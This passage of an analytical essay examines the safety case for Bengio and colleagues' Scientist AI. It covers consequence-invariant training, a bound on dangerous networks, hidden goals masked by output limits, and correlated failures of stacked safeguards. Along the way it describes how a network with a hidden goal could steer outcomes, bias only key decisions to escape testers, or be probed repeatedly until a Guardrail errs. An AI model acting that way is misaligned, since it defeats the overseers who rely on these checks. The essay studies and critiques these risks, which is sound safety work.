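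The forecast-driven counter, which a memoryless network could hold near 50, shows how the first condition works. Here the relabelling swaps up with down, so that position 10 becomes position −10. Let b(n) be the amount by which the network's forecast of an upward move at position n exceeds 1/2. A consequence-invariant network must satisfy

b(−n) = −b(n)

and therefore b(0) = 0. The network that steers towards 50 has b = 1/4 at −10, at 0 and at 10, so it breaks the condition at all three positions. The same reasoning excludes steering from every side towards any other single target away from zero.

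Bengio and colleagues point out that a network that always pushes the counter towards 0 still satisfies the condition, because the relabelling leaves 0 where it is. A network can also push towards 50 from positive positions and towards −50 from negative ones without violating the condition. A consequence-invariant network could therefore reliably set off an alarm that triggers whenever the counter is 50 steps from 0 in either direction.

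A richer set of symmetries gives more protection. In a second example, the counter moves around a circle, and a random offset after deployment makes every starting position equally likely. Relabellings can now turn any position into any other, so a consequence-invariant network must give the same forecast everywhere and can't steer towards any position.

Real outcomes seldom have such convenient counterparts. If the past makes it 60 per cent likely that a regulator will tighten its rules and 40 per cent likely that it will relax them, swapping the two outcomes changes their probabilities, so the condition doesn't allow it. Other relabellings would rearrange the chance events behind the decision, but they might turn "the regulator tightens its rules" into an event that no query of reasonable length could describe. Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how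 many counterparts the network's queries can express, which they call a critical caveat but do not analyse.

Bengio and colleagues require only the training, not the network, to meet the condition, because an imperfect network will almost certainly make asymmetric errors. Symmetric training can still produce an asymmetric network. For example, 1% of runs might produce a network that steers towards 50, and another 1% might produce a network that steers towards −50.

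If the initial networks are also symmetric, training must produce these two kinds of network equally often. If there are 1,000 interchangeable outcomes and each network can steer towards only one, at most one run in 1,000 can produce a network that steers towards a given outcome. This follows from the definition, although the paper does not state it. This limit is useful protection against one specific harm, but much less useful if many of the 1,000 outcomes are harmful.

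### A bound on dangerous networks

The main theorem of the 2026 paper uses a counting argument. Bengio and colleagues sort networks into narrow bands according to their training loss, so that each band contains networks with about the same overall error. Within each band, some fraction of the networks would be dangerous if people deployed them behind the Guardrail. Let R be the largest such fraction in any band among randomly initialised networks, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases the fraction within a band. Then, at every step of training,

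P(the network is dangerous) ≤ C × R

In each band, the initial fraction is at most R, and the fraction after training is at most C times the initial fraction. The fraction after training is therefore at most C × R in every band, and so is the average over the bands.

If R is one in a trillion and C, the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction, is a million, the probability of a dangerous network is at most one in a million. If R is one in 10,000 and C is 10,000, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. The theorem's safety guarantee therefore depends on the sizes of R and C, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

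Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a network that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm to 100 users might require the network to approve 100 harmful replies to each user. If each of these 10,000 errors occurred in 1 per cent of networks, independently of the others, the fraction of networks making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10^−20,000. They call this only an illustration, since their theorem doesn't assume independence.

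A more careful estimate in the paper's appendix uses geometry. Imagine a network's errors as an arrow in a space with d dimensions, where each dimension is an independent way of being wrong. In the simplest case, all networks in a band have arrows of the same length, and every direction is equally likely. Suppose that m of the dimensions matter for a particular harm. The danger score v is the fraction of the arrow's squared length that lies in those dimensions. Its average is m/d, and Bengio and colleagues give this limit on the fraction of networks with a score of at least v:

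exp[−(d/2) × D(v, m/d)], where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Suppose 10 of 1,000 dimensions matter for harm, and a network is dangerous if its score is at least 0.1, ten times the average. Then D(0.1, 0.01) is about 0.1445. Multiplying by 500 gives 72.2, and the limit is about 4 in 10^32. If 1 of 100 dimensions matters for harm, D is the same but the multiplier falls to 50, so the limit rises to about 7 in 10,000.

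However, the printed formula has the two arguments of D in the wrong order. The standard derivation gives D(m/d, v), which is about 0.0713 in both cases. In the smaller case, which has one harm-relevant dimension, an exact calculation confirms the mistake. About 13 in 10,000 networks score at least 0.1, which is more than the supposed maximum of 7 in 10,000.

| Dimensions | Harm-relevant dimensions | Limit from the printed formula | Corrected limit | Exact fraction |
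|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 in 10^32 | 3 in 10^16 | 6 in 10^18 |
| 100 | 1 | 7 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 | 13 in 10,000 |

The corrected limits are much weaker, but dangerous networks still become exponentially rarer as the number of dimensions grows, if the proportion of harm-relevant dimensions stays fixed.

### When dangerous errors are cheap or connected

The geometric estimate depends heavily on the assumption that errors are equally likely in every direction. Bengio and colleagues warn that it can collapse if harmful errors lie along flat directions, where the network can change a lot with little effect on its training loss.

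If training penalises squared errors in the 10 harm-relevant dimensions only a tenth as much as in the other 990, networks with the same loss can have squared errors ten times as large in those 10 dimensions. The fraction of networks with a danger score of at least 0.1 then rises from 6 in 10^18 to about 36 per cent. A tenfold difference is plausible, since training gives little weight to queries it rarely includes, and small errors near a Guardrail threshold add very little to the loss. The minimum weight for safety-relevant queries would help, but the 2026 paper doesn't specify how large it must be.

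Errors in a neural network are also not independent, because the same weights produce all the answers. In the chatbot example, a network might learn the rule that any reply that comforts the user is safe, and this one rule could produce all 10,000 errors. If one network in a million learned it, the fraction of dangerous networks would be at least one in a million, not 10^−20,000. The number of dimensions that matters is therefore closer to the number of independent rules a network could learn than to the number of queries it could answer.

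An inner optimizer would be an extreme case, because it could use a single objective to generate any number of errors that fit together, without storing each one separately. This possibility still concerns Bengio and colleagues. They argue that such an optimizer would have to either reveal its agency in explanations that people can check or maintain a coordinated pattern of errors, and that their theorem covers the second case.

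The theorem covers such a network in the sense that the network counts towards R, but this doesn't make such networks rare. If search is a compact way to make good predictions, as Hubinger's account of inner optimizers suggests, such networks might be much more common among accurate networks than among inaccurate ones. The rarity of dangerous patterns among random errors would then be weak evidence of how common they are in the low-loss bands where training ends up.

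Some harms do not require coordination. A single mistaken approval might release instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that are unlikely to result from one wrong prediction, because the geometry provides little protection when there are few harm-relevant dimensions and few dimensions overall, as the second row of the table shows.

### How much training could enrich the danger

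The paper's "No large dangerous-set enrichment" condition requires only that some finite C exists, which is weaker than its name suggests. If one network in a billion is dangerous in some band, training can increase that fraction by at most a factor of a billion, because the fraction can't exceed 1. With a finite number of bands, a finite C therefore always exists, so the condition's strength depends on how large C is.

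Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training has no signal that points towards dangerous networks. Training could still favour them if a feature that affects training happened to be more common among them. For example, networks that understate harm might have smoother loss surfaces, which would make them easier for gradient descent to reach. They propose checking whether gradients, errors and other information available to the training algorithm can predict which networks of similar loss are dangerous.

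A more detailed version of the bound shows how much accidental enrichment the argument can tolerate. Within one band, the fraction of dangerous networks after training is at most

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − S)

Here K measures accidental enrichment during training, K₀ measures any initial bias towards dangerous networks, N is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm, and S is the rarity due to geometry. Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to grow roughly in proportion to m, the number of harm-relevant dimensions.

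In the example with 1,000 dimensions, the corrected value of S is 35.7, and m is 10. If K and ln N are each 10 and there is no initial bias, the fraction of dangerous networks is at most about 1.6 in 10 million. If K and ln N are each 20, the exponent is positive, so the bound exceeds 1. K and ln N are proportional to m in both cases, so the argument needs an estimate of the constant of proportionality, which the paper doesn't provide.

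Bengio and colleagues suggest starting training with a network whose answers are all close to 0.5. This might help, because such a network is far from dismissing any harm. However, most harms are unlikely, so an accurate network has to give them low probabilities. The initial caution may therefore provide less protection in the low-loss bands.

The ideal Bayesian answers also need an assumption about their combined risk. A Guardrail that blocks any answer raising the log-odds of harm by 0.1 or more would allow 100 answers that each raised them by 0.09. If the effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 9, and a one-in-a-million probability of harm would become about 8 in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and require developers to check or assume that the total risk stays within a limit.

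### Hidden agendas among the hypotheses

Even a network that matched its training target perfectly might inherit a problem from it. A Bayesian posterior averages over many theories, and some of these might explain the data while also containing hidden instructions or goals. Bengio and colleagues (2025) attribute this concern to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who raised it in 2016.

They reply that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer and so lowers its prior weight. Ten extra bits of instructions would reduce that weight by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more. They also expect such theories to make worse predictions, partly because of the pressure to save computation.

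Suppose an honest theory of toxicity gives a compound a 1.2 per cent chance of causing serious harm. A second theory fits all past data equally well but uses 10 extra bits of instructions to rate this manufacturer's new products as harmless, so more data of the same kind will never reduce its weight. But the extra bits leave it with about a thousandth of the first theory's weight, so the weighted average of the two estimates falls only to about 1.199 per cent.

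There are 1,024 possible ways to add 10 bits, however, and together they have as much weight as the honest theory. Their effect on the estimate depends on how many of them encode a harmful agenda. If 1 in 100 did, and all of those rated the compound harmless, the average would fall only to about 1.19 per cent. Theories with hidden agendas can substantially lower an estimate of harm only if they have a large share of the total weight.

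They could gain such a share if they predicted some of the data better than the honest theories. A theory that gave ten observations twice the probability that the honest theories gave them would fully offset its 10-bit penalty. The reply also assumes that an agenda is something added to an honest theory. A theory might instead describe an intelligent agent that works out what the data should be, and that description could be shorter than a long list of separate facts about the world.

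The 2026 paper assumes that the system can consider at least one correct model of the world. Other theories shouldn't be able to outperform that model consistently. But a network with limited computation might not be able to use it, and a simpler theory with an agenda might then do better in practice.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) also argue that the posterior can contain a theory that models a malicious agent without being such an agent itself. If the evidence strongly supported that theory, people could find it by asking the system for its explanations, and the Guardrail would become more cautious because it would predict harm from the agent. This reply is convincing if the theory correctly predicts what the agent will do, but less so if the theory does harm through wrong predictions that make an action look safe.

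They treat the remaining possibility, that a hidden process in the weights understates harm, as a deviation from the posterior. A network with such a process would therefore be one of the dangerous networks that their theorem is meant to show are rare.

### The missing experiment

The 2026 paper reports no test of the theorem on a trained network. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks from different starting points, grouping them by loss and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. Measuring R directly is harder because a randomly initialised network almost never has the low loss of a trained one. To do so, the paper suggests using sampling methods from statistical physics.

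If researchers trained 3,000 small predictors and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95 per cent confident that training produces a dangerous network less than about once in 1,000 runs. That limit is far higher than the 3 in 10^16 of the corrected geometric example. If one of the 3,000 were dangerous, probably either the initial fraction was much larger than the geometry suggests or training had increased it about a trillionfold.

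## Whether limiting expression is enough as capability grows

The safety theorem for Scientist AI depends on quantities that nobody has measured, so developers can't yet use it to show that no goal has formed. Even if a trained predictor has a hidden goal that statelessness, a compute bound and an output restriction only mask, those limits might be enough. A goal does no harm if the network has no means to advance it, and engineers can inspect the limits more easily than the weights.

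### Arguments from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It can rest on inability, meaning that the system couldn't cause serious harm whatever its goals. Sometimes the system lacks the skill, as when a language model can't write working malware, and the argument no longer holds once a later version can. A system may also lack the means to cause harm, and this kind of inability can last much longer.

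Suppose a hospital uses the number a network outputs only to choose between two approved drugs, one that cures 70 per cent of patients and one that cures 60 per cent. If 1,000 patients a year need treatment, a network with a hidden goal could prevent at most about 100 cures a year, by steering every patient to the weaker drug. This limit follows from the hospital's rule and doesn't depend on how capable the network is, so it would hold for a superhuman network too.

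This is the best case for masking, but it holds only while the number affects nothing else. If the hospital began using the same network to decide which experimental compounds to test on people, the hospital would need to redo the calculation.

A general-purpose predictor rarely has so few possible outcomes. When a Guardrail checks an agent's plans, the worst outcome is the most harmful plan that the agent might propose and the Guardrail might wrongly allow. More capable agents can propose more harmful plans, so one wrong estimate from the Guardrail can do more damage even if its network stays the same.

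### More influence through the same channel

If nobody has limited the outcomes in advance, the damage a masked goal can do depends on the network's skill. Similarly, Bengio expects misbehaviour by agents that learn by trial and error to become more severe unless developers change how they train the most advanced models, because larger models that train for longer are better at searching for ways to achieve their goals. Scientist AI avoids that kind of training, but if a goal formed in it anyway, a more capable version would also be better at searching for ways to achieve it.

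The forecast-driven counter shows how a network can gain influence through skill while its limits stay the same. Suppose each query now contains only indirect clues to the counter's position, from which the network infers whether the counter is above or below the target of 50. As before, it forecasts a 3/4 chance of an upward move when it infers that the counter is too low and a 1/4 chance when it infers that the counter is too high. If it guesses right only half the time, it has no influence and the counter moves at random.

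If the network is right 60 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the counter spends about 39 per cent of its time within two steps of 50. If the network is right 90 per cent of the time, that share rises to 87 per cent, close to the 93 per cent for a network that knows the exact position. All these networks receive the same kind of query, keep no memory and return one number, and all their forecasts are self-fulfilling. The information in the query limits their influence, and a more capable network gets closer to that limit.

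Greater capability also makes steering harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 decisions a year depend on a network's numbers, but only ten matter to its goal. A network that can't identify those ten would have to bias all 1,000 answers. A more capable one could bias just those ten and have the same effect, so its average bias would be a hundredth as large. A tester who checked randomly chosen answers would need to check about 10,000 times as many to notice the bias. The tester could check only the important decisions, but would have to recognise them.

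In 2026, agents under test reached systems outside their test environments. These incidents are only indirect evidence about masking, because the agents that *AI Safety* describes had tools and were not restricted predictors.

### What would have to stay fixed

Statelessness keeps its value only if engineers control what goes into each query. Capable systems are especially useful on long projects, which require long contexts containing earlier results. Bengio and colleagues (2026) allow the Guardrail's context to include a history of past queries. Without any history, a Guardrail could approve a harmful sequence one step at a time. But a history can also give a system with a hidden goal the record of progress that statelessness was meant to withhold.

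The Scaffold could instead keep a running total of estimated risk in ordinary code, without passing it to the network. This would catch many small risks that add up, but it would miss steps that are dangerous only in combination, because the network would never process them together.

A compute bound would have to cover all the computation behind an answer, including repeated calls to the network. A tight bound conflicts with accuracy, because halving the random error means averaging over four times as many of the Explainer's sets of statements. In the earlier example, going from 20 sets to 80 would raise the number of calls from 220 to 880.

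Limiting a network to a fixed number of operations doesn't determine how much planning it can do with them. Further training can store better shortcuts in the weights, so a later network may plan further ahead with the same number of operations. Allowing more operations would loosen the limit and also weaken the pressure against hidden planning.

With an output restriction, the number's precision, who receives it and what they do with it would all have to stay fixed. Heavy use makes precision harder to limit. Suppose developers allow an entire deployment to raise the log-odds of some harm by up to 1 and divide this allowance equally among its answers, as Bengio and colleagues suggest for deployments of limited length. With 1,000 answers, each may add 0.001 if the effects add up. For a harm with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the Guardrail must then distinguish 1.000 from 1.001 in 10,000, which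 takes about 24 binary digits. A million answers would require about 34.

Extra digits give the network more room to hide information, although engineers could keep them inside the Scaffold and round the number that people see. It would be much harder to make the network accurate enough for those digits to mean anything. A risk limit that worked for a thousand answers could therefore fail for a million, even if the network stayed the same.

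### Persuasion through a narrow channel

People who use a capable predictor will often want reasons as well as a number, and reasons can persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much persuasion remains when the channel becomes narrower, in four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had discussed a non-political subject with an AI.

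The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn cash bonuses. They moved participants by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

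Limiting the AI's output had a much larger effect. The unrestricted systems wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its 4.1-point advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This is good evidence that narrowing a channel can remove an advantage without changing the weights. But the restricted AI still moved participants by about 9.7 points. Cutting its messages by four fifths removed only about 30 per cent of its effect.

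The likely explanation is that the number of factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, and participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

A bare probability makes only one claim. If the effect kept falling with the logarithm of the number of claims, a conversation with one claim would move people by less than half a point. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and a probability from a trusted forecasting system might have more influence than a sentence from a stranger. A number can also affect a decision without persuading anyone, if a program compares it with a threshold. The study is therefore stronger evidence for restricting text than for assuming a number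 is harmless.

It also leaves open whether the tie would last. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether stronger models gain more than weaker ones under the same word limit. Code that cuts off an answer limits length more firmly than an instruction to be brief. In their study, some models regularly exceeded the requested length and others fell short, so the researchers had to adjust the target every day to get the right average.

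Among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Lasting influence would therefore probably take repeated conversations, although the study didn't test whether their effects accumulate. Statelessness might do little to prevent such influence, because a model can have the same slant in every conversation without remembering earlier ones.

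### Weights outside their limits

Even perfect limits protect people only while the network stays inside them. The guarantee in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that developers build around the predictor. Misuse and the building of such agents both become more likely as the network becomes more useful, and their consequences depend on whether training prevented a hidden goal or the limits only masked it.

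Suppose a thief copies the weights and runs them with a long memory and no Guardrail. If training kept the model from forming a goal, the thief has a powerful forecasting tool that can be used for harm but won't pursue goals of its own. If the limits only masked a goal, the copy has that goal and the means to advance it.

The same difference appears when a company puts the network into an agentic scaffold. If the network has no goal, the system's only goal is the one in the scaffold's code. A network with a masked goal could skew the estimates behind every step of the plan, making the steps that serve its own goal look safest or most likely to succeed.

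Fine-tuning can also defeat prevention. If the company rewards the network for results, such as sales that follow its forecasts, training could create a goal where none existed. Bengio and colleagues accept that training the predictor on live interaction and its downstream effects would fall outside the setting they analyse and bring back the pressure their design excludes.

They also address a commercial reason for doing so, since a system that can't search or experiment might lose to one that can. They propose letting the Scaffold use tools and judging any learned component that selects the tools by whether its choices improve predictions. For instance, a component that searches medical records would earn credit if the results made an estimate of liver damage more accurate, but not if the estimate led a hospital to buy a drug. This might satisfy many users, but it wouldn't stop someone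 else who had the weights from training them to increase sales.

Masking could be enough for a network with one narrow use, a fixed list of outcomes and well-guarded weights. It is a poor basis for trusting a general-purpose predictor, because developers would have to rule out many of the uses that make greater capability valuable.

### Whether more compute makes a predictor safer

LawZero holds that greater capability makes its predictor safer, because it brings the answers closer to the correct probabilities. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper gives a simple version of this argument for readers who doubt its main theorem. As training continues, the network's answers approach those of the ideal Bayesian predictor, so the system behind the Guardrail increasingly behaves as if it used that predictor. If the ideal system keeps the total added risk within the limit, the trained system eventually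 will too. This argument needs no assumption about how rare dangerous networks are.

The convergence argument is a strong reason to reject the idea that a more capable predictor must be more dangerous. But it describes where training ends up and guarantees nothing about a network with a particular budget. It also assumes a fixed collection of queries with a maximum length, so if each new version accepts longer contexts, training has a new target each time. The ideal predictor is also limited to what the data support, so more computation won't reveal a hazard that the data don't contain.

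Bengio and colleagues also show that, if the network converges as they assume, confident mistakes become an ever smaller share of its answers. A confident mistake is a probability close to 0 or 1 when the ideal answer is much less certain. The number of these mistakes can still grow if use rises faster than their share falls. If their share fell from one in a million to one in 10 million while use rose from a million queries a year to a billion, the expected number would rise from 1 a year to 100.

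An agent could also look for the Guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the Guardrail wrongly allows one in a million versions of a harmful plan, and its errors are independent. An agent that submitted 10,000 versions would have about a 1 per cent chance of getting one through, and one that submitted a million would have about a 63 per cent chance. The Scaffold could limit the number of attempts, but that limit would have to hold as agents became faster and more numerous. The 2026 paper's guarantee does not cover adversarial queries.

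Critics in an online discussion of the 2025 paper accepted that its measures would probably reduce agency but expected them to fail at superhuman capability. One argued that a sufficiently powerful system would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that mismatches between its model of the world and reality could then work like persistent goals, even if it had no hidden goal in the usual sense and all its predictions were accurate. As the counter shows, accurate predictions alone don't rule this out.

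Another objection was that a predictor that learns without outcome rewards might need more computation to match the ability of a system that learns from them, because agency is useful. The predictor probably develops less agency for a given amount of computation, but the additional computation could bring back some of the agency it avoided.

A small example shows what this depends on. Suppose that removing outcome rewards divides the tendency to form a hidden goal by 100, that the predictor needs 10 times as much computation to match an agent's ability, and that the tendency grows with the kth power of computation. Compared with the agent's, the predictor's tendency is then

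10^k / 100

If k is 1, the predictor is ten times less likely to form a hidden goal. If k is 2, it has no advantage, and if k is 3, it is ten times more likely to form one. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the critic thought answering the question might take experiments.

A defender of the approach replied that training on outcomes is what selects for agency. On this view, agency becomes more likely as the training signal depends more on outcomes, covers a longer period and connects the system more tightly to the world. Training a system on a company's share price, with many actions a second over several years, would almost guarantee a powerful agent if the system became competent. Reinforcement learning for today's language models uses shorter tasks with weaker connections to the world, and Scientist AI would be at the opposite end of the range from the share-price system.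 The defender accepted that an agent could still form in Scientist AI by accident.

This reply is persuasive about the direct effect of training, and the MONA experiments support it for short tasks. In the example, it gives a reason to expect a large reduction in agency for the same amount of computation. But it doesn't determine k, the rate at which the remaining tendency grows, so it answers only half of the objection about computation.

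The critic who raised that objection gave the extreme case of drawing a network's weights at random until the network happens to make few errors. This process uses no outcome rewards and an enormous amount of computation, and the critic doubted that anyone considered it safer than ordinary training. The reasoning behind the 2026 bound implies that it would produce a dangerous network with probability at most R, the largest fraction of networks that are dangerous at any level of error. LawZero expects R to be tiny, but it could be large if inner optimizers are common among the most accurate networks.

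## Whether stacked constraints fail independently or together

Developers who can't rely on any single limit can combine several. Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that constraining one pillar of agency would be enough, but they constrain both affordances and goal-directedness for redundancy. They consider this especially important because agency comes in degrees. Training might weaken a network's tendency to form goals without eliminating it, and limited affordances would then reduce the harm any remaining goal could do.

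Engineers call stacking safeguards defence in depth, and nuclear power plants rely on it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection depends on whether the safeguards fail at the same time. If ten safeguards each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.0000000001. If they always fail together, it is 0.1, the same as for a single safeguard.

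### Three constraints with the same failure rate

The same arithmetic applies to the limits on the inference network. Assume that the network has a hidden goal, that statelessness, the compute bound and the output restriction could each prevent serious harm alone, and that each fails with an illustrative probability of 0.05.

If three constraints each fail with probability 0.05 and their failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.05³, or 0.000125. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which assumes that some fraction of each component's failures has a cause that disables every component. If that fraction is a tenth, the shared cause alone disables all three constraints with probability 0.005.

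The shared cause could also be the network's own capability. Suppose the network has a 0.04 chance of becoming capable enough to defeat all three constraints, and each constraint otherwise fails with a probability of about 0.01. Each constraint still fails with an overall probability of about 0.05, but all three now fail together with a probability of about 0.04.

| Relationship between failures | Each constraint fails | All three fail | All four fail, if developers add another |
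|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.05 | 0.000125 | 0.00000625 |
| A tenth have a shared cause | 0.05 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |
| One capability level defeats all | 0.05 | 0.040 | 0.040 |

A fourth constraint cuts the risk by a factor of twenty if failures are independent, but barely changes it otherwise. Testing one constraint at a time can't distinguish these cases because the individual failure rates are the same. Testing all three existing constraints together would help identify the beta-factor case, which would produce about five joint failures in 1,000 trials, while independent failures would probably produce none.

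In the capability case, even joint tests would mislead developers who ran them before the network reached the dangerous level. Each constraint would fail in about 1 per cent of trials, and all three would fail together in about 1 in 900,000. The developers would conclude that the system was extremely safe, although the risk was 1 in 25.

The table also assumes that each constraint is sufficient alone, which is doubtful. If safety required all three to hold, the probability of failure would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 0.14, and each added constraint would raise it. Some constraints also depend on others. A network with persistent memory can spread a long plan over many queries, so losing statelessness can defeat the compute bound too. If the compute bound failed exactly when statelessness did, and the output restriction failed independently, all three would fail with probability 0.0025, which is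 twenty times the probability if all three failed independently.

### Cases that are hard for every safeguard

Developing safeguards separately doesn't make their failures independent. A model from software reliability theory explains why. Imagine that several teams write the same program without communicating. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. The probability that two teams' programs both fail on a random input is

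E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance. Independence would give only E[θ]², so the programs fail together more often than that unless every input is equally hard.

For example, if programs fail on 41 per cent of attempts at the hardest tenth of inputs and 1 per cent of attempts at the rest, their average failure rate is 5 per cent. Two such programs would both fail on about 1.7 per cent of inputs, compared with 0.25 per cent if their failures were independent.

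Teams that use different methods may find different inputs hard. Engineers who require this are using forced diversity. If the methods are A and B, the probability that both programs fail is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where the covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. If the two methods in the example had hard tenths that didn't overlap, both programs would fail on only 0.09 per cent of inputs. Their joint failures would be rarer than independence predicts, even though each program was no more reliable than before.

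A hard input for a constraint on the inference network is a query on which that constraint does little. Statelessness does little when the query contains a long history, a compute bound when a simple rule is enough to steer the outcome, and an output restriction when a small change in the output number crosses a threshold. These conditions can easily occur together. Suppose an agent has completed 200 steps of a project and the Guardrail must decide whether to allow the next one. The query may contain a record of the project, the estimated risk may be close to the threshold, and a hidden goal may need only a simple rule such as "favour this supplier". Failures of the three constraints would then be positively correlated in one of the system's main uses.

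Dung and Mai cite an experiment suggesting that methods for training language models can also fail on the same case. Hubinger and a different group of co-authors reported in 2024 that training on human feedback, fine-tuning on good answers and adversarial training could together fail to remove a backdoor that made a model misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. A likely explanation is that none of these methods changes what a model does in situations its training examples don't cover.

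### One network for the answer and the check

In the deployment that Bengio and colleagues analyse in their 2026 paper, the inference network is its own Guardrail. It might estimate the probability that a compound damages the liver and then, as the Guardrail, the probability of a specified harm if the system releases that answer. A random error in one estimate need not affect the other, but a false belief underlying both would affect both.

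Suppose that the three animal studies in the earlier example found liver damage, but the network wrongly attributes it to a contaminated batch and reports that the compound is safe. The Guardrail then assesses the risk that at least 50 people in a city will suffer liver failure within a year. If the system withholds its answer, the risk from other causes is 1 per cent. If the system releases the answer, doctors will prescribe the compound and the true risk will be 20 per cent, an increase of about 3.2 in log-odds. Because of its mistake about the studies, the network estimates a risk of only 1.1 per cent, an increase of 0.1. With a threshold of 1, the Guardrail would release the answer.

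Comparing log-odds protects against a different shared error. If the network understated all risks tenfold, its estimate would be 0.3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000 for release, and 0.1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 for withholding. The difference in log-odds would still be about 1.1, so the Guardrail would make the same decision. A shared error is therefore more dangerous when it concerns what the answer will cause than when it scales both estimates equally.

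The Explainer doesn't provide an independent check either. The 2026 paper describes it as a device for computational efficiency, not an independent source of truth, because the inference network evaluates every statement it proposes. Bengio and colleagues argue that a false assurance of safety would be harder to maintain through a chain of such statements, since training penalises chains with inconsistent probabilities. This should help against isolated errors, but the contaminated batch would make a coherent explanation, with each step supporting the next.

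The 2025 paper suggests that another instance of Scientist AI could guard the system when the stakes are high. A copy with the same weights would add no protection against errors in those weights, because it would give the same answer to the same question. A separately trained network would make different random errors but might share errors that come from the data. Suppose a network overlooks a hazard with probability 0.01, of which 0.004 is due to missing evidence and 0.006 to chance in training. Two separately trained networks would both overlook it with probability about 0.004, and training ten networks on the same data would not improve on that.

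A second network would therefore be worthwhile but couldn't replace different evidence. There is also a reason to make the guard similar to the system it guards. The 2025 paper requires the guard to be at least as capable as that system, so that the system can't easily get around it. A simple program would be less likely to share the network's mistakes, but also less likely to understand a subtle plan. Bengio and colleagues propose adapting an existing language model as a guard in the short term, but if developers built the agent from the same model, both could have the same blind spots.

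Contradictory queries are another shared weakness. The Guardrail is meant to reject them, but it relies on the network to detect that a query assumes something impossible. The Guardrail's own query typically includes the context of the original one, so if the network misses the contradiction, both the answer and the harm estimate could be arbitrary.

### Errors that must cover many queries

Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper addresses the worry that one error could corrupt both the answer and the check. Its argument that dangerous networks are rare concerns harms that require many coordinated errors, so misleading the Guardrail once would not be enough to cause them.

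The reply works best when the queries depend on different beliefs, because independence between queries can then make up for the lack of independence between the answer and the check. Suppose a harm occurs only if the system wrongly approves 20 products, each with a different hidden hazard. If the network has a 1 per cent chance of a false belief about each hazard, and each false belief corrupts both the answer and the check, the Guardrail provides no protection on any single product. But if the beliefs are independent, the network has only a 10^−40 probability of approving all 20.

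However, if all 20 products contain the same hazardous ingredient, there could be a 1 per cent chance that one false belief about it leads to all 20 approvals. The chatbot example has the same weakness, since a single learned rule could produce all 10,000 errors.

Bengio and colleagues' theorem leaves out some errors that the data cause, because it defines danger by the probability of harm that the ideal Bayesian predictor would estimate. If the missing evidence led that predictor to consider the ingredient safe, a network that made the same mistake wouldn't count as dangerous. The theorem also covers only a single predictor, and the paper leaves deployments with several interacting ones to future work. The guarantee therefore doesn't automatically extend to a system in which a second network checks the first.

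### Decisions that remove several limits at once

People can also cause constraints to fail together. Dung and Mai distinguish specific failure modes, which affect a narrow family of safety methods, from general ones, which may affect very different methods. For example, debate between AI systems fails as a safety method if persuading a judge of the truth is no easier than persuading them of a falsehood, but that failure wouldn't affect a limit on memory. General failure modes are more worrying because they can defeat many layers of protection.

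One failure mode they discuss is being unwilling or unable to accept the safety tax, which is whatever must be given up to make a system safe, often performance. A company offering Scientist AI might find that customers prefer a competitor's product that remembers their projects, answers difficult questions in more depth and gives longer explanations. The company could decide in one meeting to allow long histories, raise the compute bound and release text. All three limits would then fail together, even if each had worked perfectly in technical tests.

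Adding constraints can make such a decision more likely. If each constraint has an independent 5 per cent chance of technical failure and adds 1 percentage point to the chance that the company abandons all of them, the total chance of failure is about 6.0 per cent with one constraint, 2.2 per cent with two and 3.0 per cent with three. The third constraint raises the total because it increases the risk of abandonment by more than it reduces the risk of technical failure.

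Checks that block answers create a similar pressure. If three independent checks each wrongly block 5 per cent of safe answers, together they block about 14 per cent. A company might respond by raising the threshold for blocking on all three. A few constraints that people will tolerate could therefore protect them better than many.

Dung and Mai also list extreme or discontinuous capability growth as a general failure mode, because some methods may work only up to a certain capability level. Gradual growth might let developers see one constraint weaken while others still held. After a sudden jump, several could fail before developers had any warning.

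Theft of the weights is another shared cause of failure. A thief who ran a copy outside the Scaffold would remove its restrictions on memory, repeated calls and use of the answers all at once.

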